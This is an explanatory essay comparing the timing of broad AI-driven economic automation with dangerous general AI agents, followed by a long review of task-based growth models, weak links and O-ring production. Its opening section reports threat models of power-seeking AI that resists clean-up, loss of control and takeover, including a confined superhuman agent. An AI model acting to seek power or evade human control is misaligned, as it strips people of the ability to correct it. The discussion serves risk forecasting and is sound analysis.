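# Which comes first: broad economic automation or dangerous general AI agents?

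## What are the two events being compared?

Many people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) expect two large changes but disagree about which will come first. One is *broad economic automation*, in which AI does a large share of the tasks that people are now paid to do, across many industries and on a scale that shows in national statistics. The other is *dangerous general agency*. A general agent is an AI system that pursues open-ended goals over long periods and across many kinds of task without step-by-step direction. It is dangerous if it is capable of causing a catastrophe or taking control from people.

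Broad economic automation and dangerous general AI agents could, at least in principle, arrive separately. A *narrow tool* does a bounded task on request and leaves the goals, sequencing and checking to people. Thousands of these tools might together automate a great deal of paid work without any general agent. One very capable agent, too expensive for most firms to run, might also be dangerous while payrolls and output look much as they did the year before. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, combines autonomy and economic performance in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra quotes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition requires both, it can't be used to ask which came first.

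### When is an agent dangerous?

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a fairly exact account of dangerous general AI agents, using three properties. The system has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model of the world covers how gaining and keeping power over people would affect its plans. None of these properties involves economic growth, and Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that AI could disempower humanity without the economy growing at any particular rate. The criteria are deliberately broad and include some systems that would not be much of a threat by themselves.

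An AI system that is able to cause harm may never do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats loss of control as also depending on whether the system has a propensity to use its abilities against people's intentions, and on where people have deployed it. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has opportunities to cause harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A system can therefore have dangerous general agency for years without hurting anyone, so the date when AI becomes dangerous should be kept separate from the date of any disaster.

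People also disagree about how bad the disaster has to be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed official and academic definitions of "loss of control" and found no consensus. Some definitions allow for recovery, while others imply that there is no clear way back. Their scheme sorts events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. It runs from "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable at great cost) to "strict" loss of control, for which their example is human extinction. An AI able to cause the bounded kind could well exist some years before one able to cause the strict kind. So two forecasters may give different dates for danger only because they have different disasters in mind.

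### Harm by an agent and harm with a tool

People can do serious harm with narrow tools, without any general agent. For example, a group might use software that is good at finding security holes to shut down a power grid, or a government might use persuasion software to silence its critics.

The difference lies in what happens once people try to stop the harm. Carlsmith's comparison is with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay. An agent seeking power would work against the clean-up. With a narrow tool the opposition comes from the people holding it, and other people have long experience of dealing with those: they can arrest them, bargain with them or cut off their supplies. (Long experience isn't the same as reliable success.)

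A general agent that does harm on a person's orders is a borderline case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for the possibility that a person could design or instruct a system to undermine human control. This still involves dangerous general agency, because the system itself has the ability to carry out the harm, even if a person supplied the motive. Misuse of a narrow tool does not involve such agency, and counting every AI-assisted catastrophe as "dangerous AI" would move the date of danger earlier, perhaps much earlier, without showing whether general agents come before or after broad economic automation.

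### Three dates for each event

Each event has at least three dates: the year the capability first exists, the year people put it to wide or serious use, and the year its effects are plain to see. The *deployment lag* is the time between when an AI capability first exists and when it is used widely enough to affect economic statistics.

The researcher Tom Davidson draws a similar distinction in the *Takeoff speeds report*, between how fast AI capabilities improve and how fast AI's impact on the world grows. He counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if the engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and would take less than a year for an organisation that made them a priority. For AI to be able to *fully automate* the task, there must also be enough computer chips to replace everyone now doing it. AI could meet both conditions before any firm had actually automated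 the task. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his best-known forecast, that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, counted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Because this forecast is about ability, the change could appear in the statistics much later.

The choice of dates can reverse the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has written a good deal on this question, describes a suitable case in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Technologies that could speed up the world economy appear several years before any dangerous agent, but take years to spread, while the agent needs much less time to do its damage. With invented years, the case might run like this:

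| | Broad economic automation | Dangerous general agency | Which is first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | 2030 | 2032 | Economy, by two years |
| In use | 2034 | 2033 | Danger, by one year |
| Effects visible | 2036 | 2035 | Danger, by one year |

Readers can accept every date in this table and still disagree about which event came first. An engineer who looks at what the technology can do will say the economy did, and a statistician will say the opposite. Mixing the rows widens the disagreement. The economy leads by five years if the economic capability (2030) is compared with the visible disaster (2035), but danger leads by four if the dangerous capability (2032) is compared with the economic statistics (2036). A fair amount of the published argument mixes rows this way, usually without saying so.

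### Measuring the economic event

The usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, or the sum of all countries' gross domestic product (GDP). Forecasters mostly care about how fast it grows, which they often express as a doubling time. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in a little over 23 years. In Davidson's historical figures, the doubling time falls from 223 years in 1820 to 83 in 1870, 33 in 1913 and 19 in 2019.

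*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defines *transformative AI* as software that makes gross world product (GWP) grow ten times faster. Cotra modeled this on the Industrial Revolution, which sped up growth by roughly the same factor. In Filan's 2021 interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra describes the change as the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five, or growing about 32% a year instead of about 2.8%.

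The definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, and in Docker's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* Cotra speaks of systems "capable of causing" the acceleration, so it isn't quite a prediction about GWP statistics. The 2020 work estimates when someone could afford the computation to train such a system, which belongs in the top row of the table above. By design, the definition also doesn't specify what kind of AI would cause the acceleration. Cotra told Filan that a collection of specialised models might do so before any single general one could, so "transformative AI" might be many narrow tools.

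In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used world output differently, to describe the shape of the change. "Takeoff" is the transition from AI that matters somewhat to AI that overwhelms everything else. He called it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) The four years must end before the one year starts. Otherwise, any growing economy that doubled in one year would meet the definition, because its output would also at least double over any four years that included that year.

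Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. If growth is 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years before reaching 100%, output multiplies by about 2.6 over the first four years (1.10 × 1.20 × 1.30 × 1.50). It has more than doubled, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth is instead 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% before reaching 100%, output multiplies by only about 1.5 over the first four years, and the takeoff counts as fast even though growth rose every year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could also improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test, if it stays a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative.

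The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the most drastic economic change in history, and AI would matter to the economy earlier, relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems, than in a fast takeoff. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

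These measures set very different thresholds. Davidson treats even 5% world growth as a sign of something extraordinary, while Christiano's four-year doubling requires 19% and Cotra's tenfold acceleration around 30%. Broad economic automation, as defined at the start, could show up in national statistics at growth rates well below any of these. A higher threshold delays the economic event, so the claim that danger comes first is more likely to turn out true. Cotra has since moved toward milestones that don't depend on growth rates. Planned Obsolescence proposes "parity", the point at which removing the AI systems would slow work in a sector more than removing all the people. Cotra warns there that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

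### The point of no return

Kokotajlo objects that all the output measures date the wrong event. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI needs to know how long they have left to act, so *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* proposes dating the *point of no return* instead, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk.

The point of no return can come well before anything that looks like a takeover. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them to stop. The takeover might take years, but the outcome would already be settled. Two other examples involve no general agent. In one, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down becomes politically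 impossible, while safety research falls behind. In the other, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the problem seriously. Kokotajlo adds that influence may be lost gradually over years rather than at a single point.

The point of no return is harder to identify than a change in GWP. Statistical offices publish GWP, but the point of no return depends on a judgement about what people could still have done, and two well-informed observers could disagree about it long afterwards. Kokotajlo accepts this loss of precision in order to measure what matters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that worries of this kind confuse capability with power, because what a system can do is only loosely connected to what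 it gets to do, and much depends on the environment people build around it. In their view, there is no critical point in AI's development at which human control becomes infeasible. If they are right, the year in which a dangerous capability first exists matters much less than most safety researchers suppose.

### The possible orders

In the **economy-first** scenario, AI visibly transforms output and work while the systems doing it are still too weak or too narrow to threaten human control. Christiano roughly expects this. He argues that somewhat worse versions of very powerful AI will come earlier and will already be very valuable.

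In the **danger-first** case, a dangerous agent exists, and may act, while growth is still near its old trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021, a written debate). Kokotajlo is less certain, but thinks it reasonably likely that the point of no return will come before growth noticeably accelerates. A severe enough catastrophe would prevent the economic event from ever happening.

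One possibility is that broad economic automation and dangerous general AI agents arrive nearly together, because the same abilities drive both and the delays are about equal. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects this, since both the capabilities and the delays would have to match.

**Automation may itself be the danger**, with no separate second event to wait for. People hand over work and decisions because it pays, and they lose control by doing so, as in the example of the narrow systems that nobody can afford to slow down. An economic boom would then be part of the harm.

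Which of these is right matters a great deal to anyone counting on a warning. In the economy-first order, legislators and voters see AI transform the world before it can take control, and researchers get time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. That time helps only if people use it and there is enough of it; a gap of two years is of little help to a legislature that needs five. In the danger-first order, economic statistics give no warning until it is too late to act. When the automation is itself the danger, the warning signs are also profitable, so many people will have reasons to ignore them. Kokotajlo reports sometimes hearing that transformative AI must be at least five years off, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to world output. As an argument about when AI becomes dangerous, that works only if broad automation comes first.

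## How does automating tasks turn into economic growth?

An economy produces output by completing many different tasks, most of which are of little use without the others. A hospital that can read every scan in a second still needs people to wash, move and reassure its patients. So how much AI adds to output depends partly on how well it does the tasks it takes over, and partly on what remains for people to do. Economists study this with *task-based models*, which treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by labour or machines.

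Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. In it, producers can use either workers or machines, and they choose machines only once wages are high enough to make the machines worth buying. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) added the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, alongside the old tasks from which machines displace them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) describes this distinction between displacement and new tasks as a central contribution of the approach.

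Aghion, Jones and Jones then applied the method to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. In their model, machines can take over research as well as ordinary production. Growth can explode if AI fully automates both, but a few hard-to-automate tasks may be enough to prevent this.

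The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti present the most developed version of this model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, machines and people can each improve at different rates at different tasks, and they fit it to seventy years of American data.

### When does a machine replace a worker?

A firm compares the cost of having a worker do each unit of a task with the cost of having a machine do it. Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and processes 8 insurance claims an hour, or $5 a claim. A machine that costs $12 an hour and processes 2 claims an hour costs $6 a claim, so the firm keeps the clerk. If the machine improves to 3 claims an hour, its cost falls to $4 a claim and the firm switches. A pay rise could also make the firm switch, because at $50 an hour the clerk costs $6.25 a claim, more than even the old machine.

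Capital takes over a task when ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w, where ψₖ and ψₗ are the amounts of the task that one unit of capital and one unit of labour can do, r is the cost of the capital and w is the wage.

Under this rule, if machines improve smoothly, firms switch when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes in the years afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

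Their list of tasks is fixed, unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Farmers have always had to till the soil, whether by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor, and Jones and Tonetti count each of these as a new procedure for an old task. They do this partly for simplicity. (When every task is essential, adding a new one can also reduce output, which is an awkward way to represent progress.)

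### Why is every task essential?

The model combines the tasks with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = ( Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and αᵢ is the task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

When σ is above 1, the economy can do without a task by doing more of the others. When σ is exactly 1, it can't, but unlimited output of any single task still makes total output unlimited. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as machines do more of it. That task stops limiting total output, but the terms for the other tasks keep total output finite. If the amount of some task falls to zero, its term becomes infinite and total output falls to zero.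 A *weak link* is a task that limits total output because it is scarce and the other tasks cannot replace it.

If two tasks have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, one unit of each produces an output of 1. Doing ten times as much of the first task raises output to 1.82, and doing an unlimited amount raises it only to 2. Cutting the first task to a tenth reduces output to 0.18.

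The lower σ is, the more lopsided this becomes. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two figures from Jones and Tonetti's work. A tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold loss on the same tasks cuts output by 68%. The formula reproduces both at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5 the loss would be only about 8%. (Jones draws a conclusion about AI risk from this asymmetry.)

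The evidence that σ is below 1 is mostly indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily capital replaces labour across a whole economy, and Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits for σ, because the estimates include firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines, which σ leaves out. Their March 2026 draft used 0.3 for σ. They had lowered it to 0.2 by the summer, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of their conclusions.

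Computers provide a second piece of evidence. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of national income should have grown as it became cheaper. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is fairly good evidence about the computers of the past fifty years, which needed people to direct them, but weaker evidence about machines that could also decide what to compute.

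### A worked example

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ Σ(αᵢ/Yᵢ). Average speed on a journey follows the same rule. If a driver could cover half the distance instantly, the journey would take half as long and the average speed would double. It could not rise any further, because the other half would still take as long as before.

Suppose people do every task at the start, and machines then provide unlimited output of tasks that account for a share *f* of all costs. The sum in the formula falls from 1 to 1−*f*. If the displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−*f*).

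If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−f) times as many workers, so 1/(1−f) times as much of it gets done. This multiplies output by 1/(1−f) a second time, for a total of 1/(1−f)².

| Share automated, f | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times (+2%) | 1.04 times (+4%) |
| 30% | 1.43 times (+43%) | 2.04 times (+104%) |
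| 50% | 2 times (+100%) | 4 times (+300%) |
| 90% | 10 times (+900%) | 100 times (+9,900%) |

The 2% row roughly corresponds to software. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. The other rows show that much of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete. Automating the first half of the economy doubles output if workers don't move to other tasks, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten.

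For other values of σ, output is multiplied by 1/(1−f) to the power σ/(1−σ) if workers stay and to the power 1/(1−σ) if they move. At σ = 0.2, automating half the economy adds 19% to output if workers stay and 138% if they move, so whether displaced people find other useful work matters more here than how good the machines are. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the 19% figure from Jones's essay as the effect of replacing all cognitive labour.

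The table gives upper bounds on the one-off gain for a given f and σ, partly because it assumes machines with unlimited output. If machines are ten times as productive as people, automating 90% of the economy multiplies output by 5.3 if workers stay, about half the figure in the table. The example also assumes that machines are free and use no chips or electricity that something else needed. It assumes that displaced workers are immediately as good at their new tasks as the people already there, even when an accountant becomes an electrician. Finally, it assumes that every firm adopts the technology at once, whereas *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* treats exposure to AI, adoption, reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as four separate stages.

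Growth could exceed these figures over the longer run, because the example leaves out new investment and any discoveries that make the remaining tasks easier.

Even so, they help show what the forecasts in the previous section would require. Growth of 30% a year, about the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, multiplies output by nearly 14 in a decade. For automation alone to produce that growth at σ = 0.5, machines would have to take over at least 73% of the economy in that decade if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and at least 93% if they don't.

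### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti have revised their paper several times, most recently as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper dated 23 November 2026. The numbers change between versions. The accounting figures below come from the 29 March draft.

The two economists want to explain growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that extra capital, workers and education can't account for. In American private business it averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They split it like this:

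TFP growth = baseline improvement + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

Official statistics supply most of the data the researchers needed, but not the share of tasks that machines do. They considered hiring a team of research assistants to estimate it, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They first asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in an industry, limited to tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. Then they had it estimate how far machines had taken over each task at various dates, and averaged the answers. The estimated automated share for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

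Labour productivity, suitably adjusted, grew 2.3% a year. But automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, as in the right-hand column of the table above, and at σ = 0.3 this alone contributes 1.43 × 1.7%, or about 2.4%. That leaves about −0.1% a year for baseline improvement, which includes people getting better at their tasks. For the total to reach 1.2%, machines must have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people (0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.3, less 0.1). These figures are limits rather than exact values because of the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive.

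In the next counterfactual, firms automate no further tasks after 1950, but the machines already in use improve as fast as they actually did. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The machines become so cheap that the capital share of income falls to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42% by 2023, and further improvements then make little difference to growth. Actual growth continued because machines kept spreading to new tasks.

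The general mechanism seems sound, but the 87% figure is sensitive to assumptions. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, implying that productivity would have fallen since 1950 without automation. A more serious problem is that if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call the measurement "heroic". In the January draft, which had "essentially all" of the growth disappearing, they described the use of ChatGPT as the key weak link in their results. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's contribution at "around half". Automation probably accounts for much of past growth, but the evidence doesn't support a precise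 share.

### Two simulations of the future

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks, including research. They run the model at two speeds.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the version Jones presented on 1 May 2026, growth rises from 2.0% to 3.0% a year over several decades. In the March draft, incomes in 2060 were only 13% above the old trend.

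In the second, "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 13% by 2040, compared with nearly 10% in the March draft. In that draft, income became infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always had to do some essential tasks. No forecaster expects literally infinite income, which is a sign that the model no longer describes what is physically possible. The simulated economy already grows at 4.7% when the run begins in 2020, more than twice the actual trend, so its dates are best read as years since a change that had not happened by 2020.

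Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. For the case in which the human share of tasks dwindles towards zero without reaching it, the March draft gives an approximate measure:

Φ = (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ initial growth rate

If Φ is above 1, each turn of the loop produces a bigger effect than the last and growth explodes. The computer industry's figures give (0.5% + 1.43 × 4%) ÷ 3%, or about 2. The figures for private business give (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) ÷ 3%, or just under 1. With these inputs, Φ reaches 1 at an automation rate of 1.75% a year, and ChatGPT's estimate for private business was 1.7%. Whether growth in the simulated economy eventually explodes therefore depends on a difference of 0.05 percentage points, which is much smaller than any plausible measurement error.

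Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the first simulation these futures look the same for 75 years, so whether the last tasks are automated matters less for the next few decades than it might seem.

### Why do rival estimates differ so much?

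Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, which is one of the lowest estimates. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, as 梁 (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who wants a taste of mass unemployment?"). For example, if AI affected 5% of the economy and cut costs there by 13%, productivity would rise by 0.65%.

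This estimate is low because Acemoglu expects AI to do few tasks within ten years and to save a modest amount on each. Weak links hardly affect it, because for small changes the multiplication gives about the same answer whatever σ is. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got an extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year. That is around ten times as much as Acemoglu's figure. Both estimates are for an economy in which AI remains a useful tool.

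Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) examine what happens once AI can replace human labour broadly. People are the one major input an economy can't quickly increase. If AI systems can do people's work, the workforce grows with investment, and a larger workforce also produces more ideas. They conclude that growth roughly ten times faster is plausible, but warn against high confidence.

In a simple calculation, full automation produces very fast growth only once the machines also improve. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, uses capital worth 2.5 years' output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. If machines do everything, output grows as fast as the stock of machines, which is 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year, no faster than normal. But nothing then holds output back as machines improve, so growth rises to 11% when each machine produces twice as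 much and to 27% when it produces four times as much.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has built a model called GATE that links investment in computing power to the share of tasks AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that GATE sets σ at 0.61 and allows values up to 0.83, and finds values between 0.5 and 0.67 in comparable growth models. If half of the economy could produce unlimited output and workers stayed where they were, total output would rise by 19% at σ = 0.2 and 35% at σ = 0.3, but it would nearly triple at GATE's 0.61 and multiply by about 29 at 0.83. The estimates of past capital–labour substitution that Jones and Tonetti cite can't rule out 0.61, but they give little support to 0.83.

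The growth rate also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A 19% gain spread over forty years adds about 0.4% a year, which few people would notice. The same gain over two years would add 9% a year.

Jones has worked on both kinds of forecast. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In the "modest" one AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the "extreme" one AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The extreme case has plenty of weak links left, but AI takes over so much work in so few years that growth is high anyway. (The publisher is the Anthropic Institute. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, since 30 June 2026, according to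 the author's note in Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the economist's essay.)

People who agree about AI progress can still disagree about its effect on the economy. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within ten to fifteen years. Their baseline is 4–5%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the experts they surveyed disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

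### Would general AI remove the weak links together?

In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines take over tasks gradually, and the tasks that remain are hard to automate. Critics reply that this pattern is typical of narrow machines. Engineers had to invent the combine harvester and the spreadsheet separately, and neither was much use for the other's tasks. But a general AI system that can learn most jobs might take over many tasks at about the same time.

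The model allows a rough estimate of how long further automation would take. By ChatGPT's estimate, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, that share would take nearly 80 years to fall to 5%. At the 4% rate of the computer industry, one of the fastest to automate, it would take about 33 years. For it to happen in ten years, machines would have to take over more than 13% of the remaining tasks every year, about eight times the historical rate and three times the computer industry's. The critics' view therefore requires automation to become much faster than it has been. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can hardly show whether this acceleration has begun.

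Bayesian Investor expects such a break, with robots that do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more technical criticism of the January draft. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice inventors would concentrate on bottlenecks, because that is where they could earn the most. Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, and a separate loop in which AI improves AI, but admits that these extensions are easier to suggest than to build.

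Some recent theory supports the critics. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve at a task by collecting data from doing it, and when tasks are complements, automation rises steadily until capital does every task. Capital moves towards the unautomated tasks because they are scarce. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

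The claim that general AI removes the weak links together is strongest for work done at a computer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour earns about a third of GDP. If AI did all of it, with unlimited output, and workers didn't move to other tasks, GDP would rise by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, because the physical tasks would remain. Without capable robots, even a very general AI system would leave many weak links that it can't remove directly, although it might speed up the design of robots that can. This is why Bayesian Investor's forecast depends so heavily on robots. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay with people for decades are mostly physical or personal, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building, or running a kindergarten.

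Some of those jobs may not hold back growth much even if people keep them. Bayesian Investor points out that a company expanding its factories doesn't need professional athletes. The production function treats every task as essential to all output, which is a simplification. An industry that builds chips, robots and power stations could grow very fast while nurseries and sports teams stay as they are, although the growth rate of the whole economy would then depend on how statisticians weighted the fast and slow sectors.

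Bayesian Investor goes too far in saying that σ stops mattering, and partly concedes this by expecting other weak links, such as energy, after 2030. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources, and the time organisations and governments take to change. As long as σ is below 1, the scarcest essential input limits output, whether or not it is human. But a non-human input could grow much faster than human skill, which improves by perhaps 0.5% a year at a given task in Jones and Tonetti's model. If electricity became the weak link and power companies could expand supply by 15% a year, the economy could grow about thirty times as fast as one limited by human skill.

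## What changes when every step of a job must go right?

Single jobs have weak links, just as whole economies do. Within a job, the problem is often how well people do each step rather than how much of it they get done. For example, an operation on the wrong knee is a failure even if the surgeon does every other step perfectly.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of this kind of work, *O-ring production*. Kremer took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the steps multiply:

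Output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q can be read as the chance that one step goes right. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, only about 60% of the products work (0.95¹⁰). Perfecting one step raises this to 63%, and perfecting nine raises it to 95%. Each perfected step multiplies the share of working products by about 1.05, and because that share keeps growing, the first improvement adds 3 percentage points and the tenth adds 5.

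The difference is much larger when the steps are less reliable. If each of ten steps goes right half the time, about one product in a thousand works. Perfecting one step raises that to about two in a thousand, while perfecting the last step once the other nine are perfect raises it from 50% to 100%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the labour economist David Autor on what this means for automation: when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

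Because the success rates of the steps multiply, good workers are most valuable when they work with other good workers. Suppose two people get their step right 90% of the time and two others 50%. Pairing the two better workers together and the two weaker ones together produces 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 working products on average, while mixed pairs produce only 0.90. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) keeps this property in a version of Kremer's model where each worker does two tasks. The same is true of machines. A machine that is right 80% of the time would improve a team by replacing a member who is right 70% of the time, but would harm a team by replacing one who is right 99% of the time.

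### Machines that free up time

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model to cover what workers do with the time a machine saves them. Each worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the steps, so when a machine takes over one step, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better. The paper calls this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy.

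Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker with *h* hours and productivity *a* spends *h/n* hours on each of *n* steps, at quality *a·h/n*. If machines take *k* steps, the quality of each remaining step rises to *a·h/(n−k)*. Let *m* be the machine's quality divided by the worker's original quality. For a job of ten steps, output relative to the original is then:

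mᵏ × (10/(10−k))^(10−k)

The first part is the loss from using worse machines, and the second is the gain from the freed time. The last column of the table assumes that each machine costs twice the value of the worker's original output.

| Steps automated, k | Output, m = 0.5 | Output, m = 0.9 | Output less machine costs, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
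| 2 | 1.49 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | **1.52** | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 14.1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 18.9 | **8.9** |
| 6 | 0.61 | **20.8** | 8.8 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 10.8 | −5.2 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 3.9 | −14.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | −19.7 |

If machines are free, it is best to automate three steps when the machines are half as good as the worker, and six when they are 90% as good. Automating every step is a mistake in both cases because it leaves no human time to make up for the machines' lower quality.

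The twentyfold gain isn't realistic, because it depends on quality rising in proportion to time without limit. Doubling the hours spent on all ten steps would then multiply output by 1,024. If quality is instead the chance of getting a step right, it can't exceed 100%. The worker who gets each step right 95% of the time gets the whole job right 60% of the time. Automating one step frees enough time to perfect the other nine, so a machine with *m* = 0.9, which is right 85.5% of the time, raises the success rate of the whole job to 85.5%. Automating a second step would lower it to 73%. The best number of steps to automate falls from six to one, and a machine with *m* = 0.5 isn't worth using at all.

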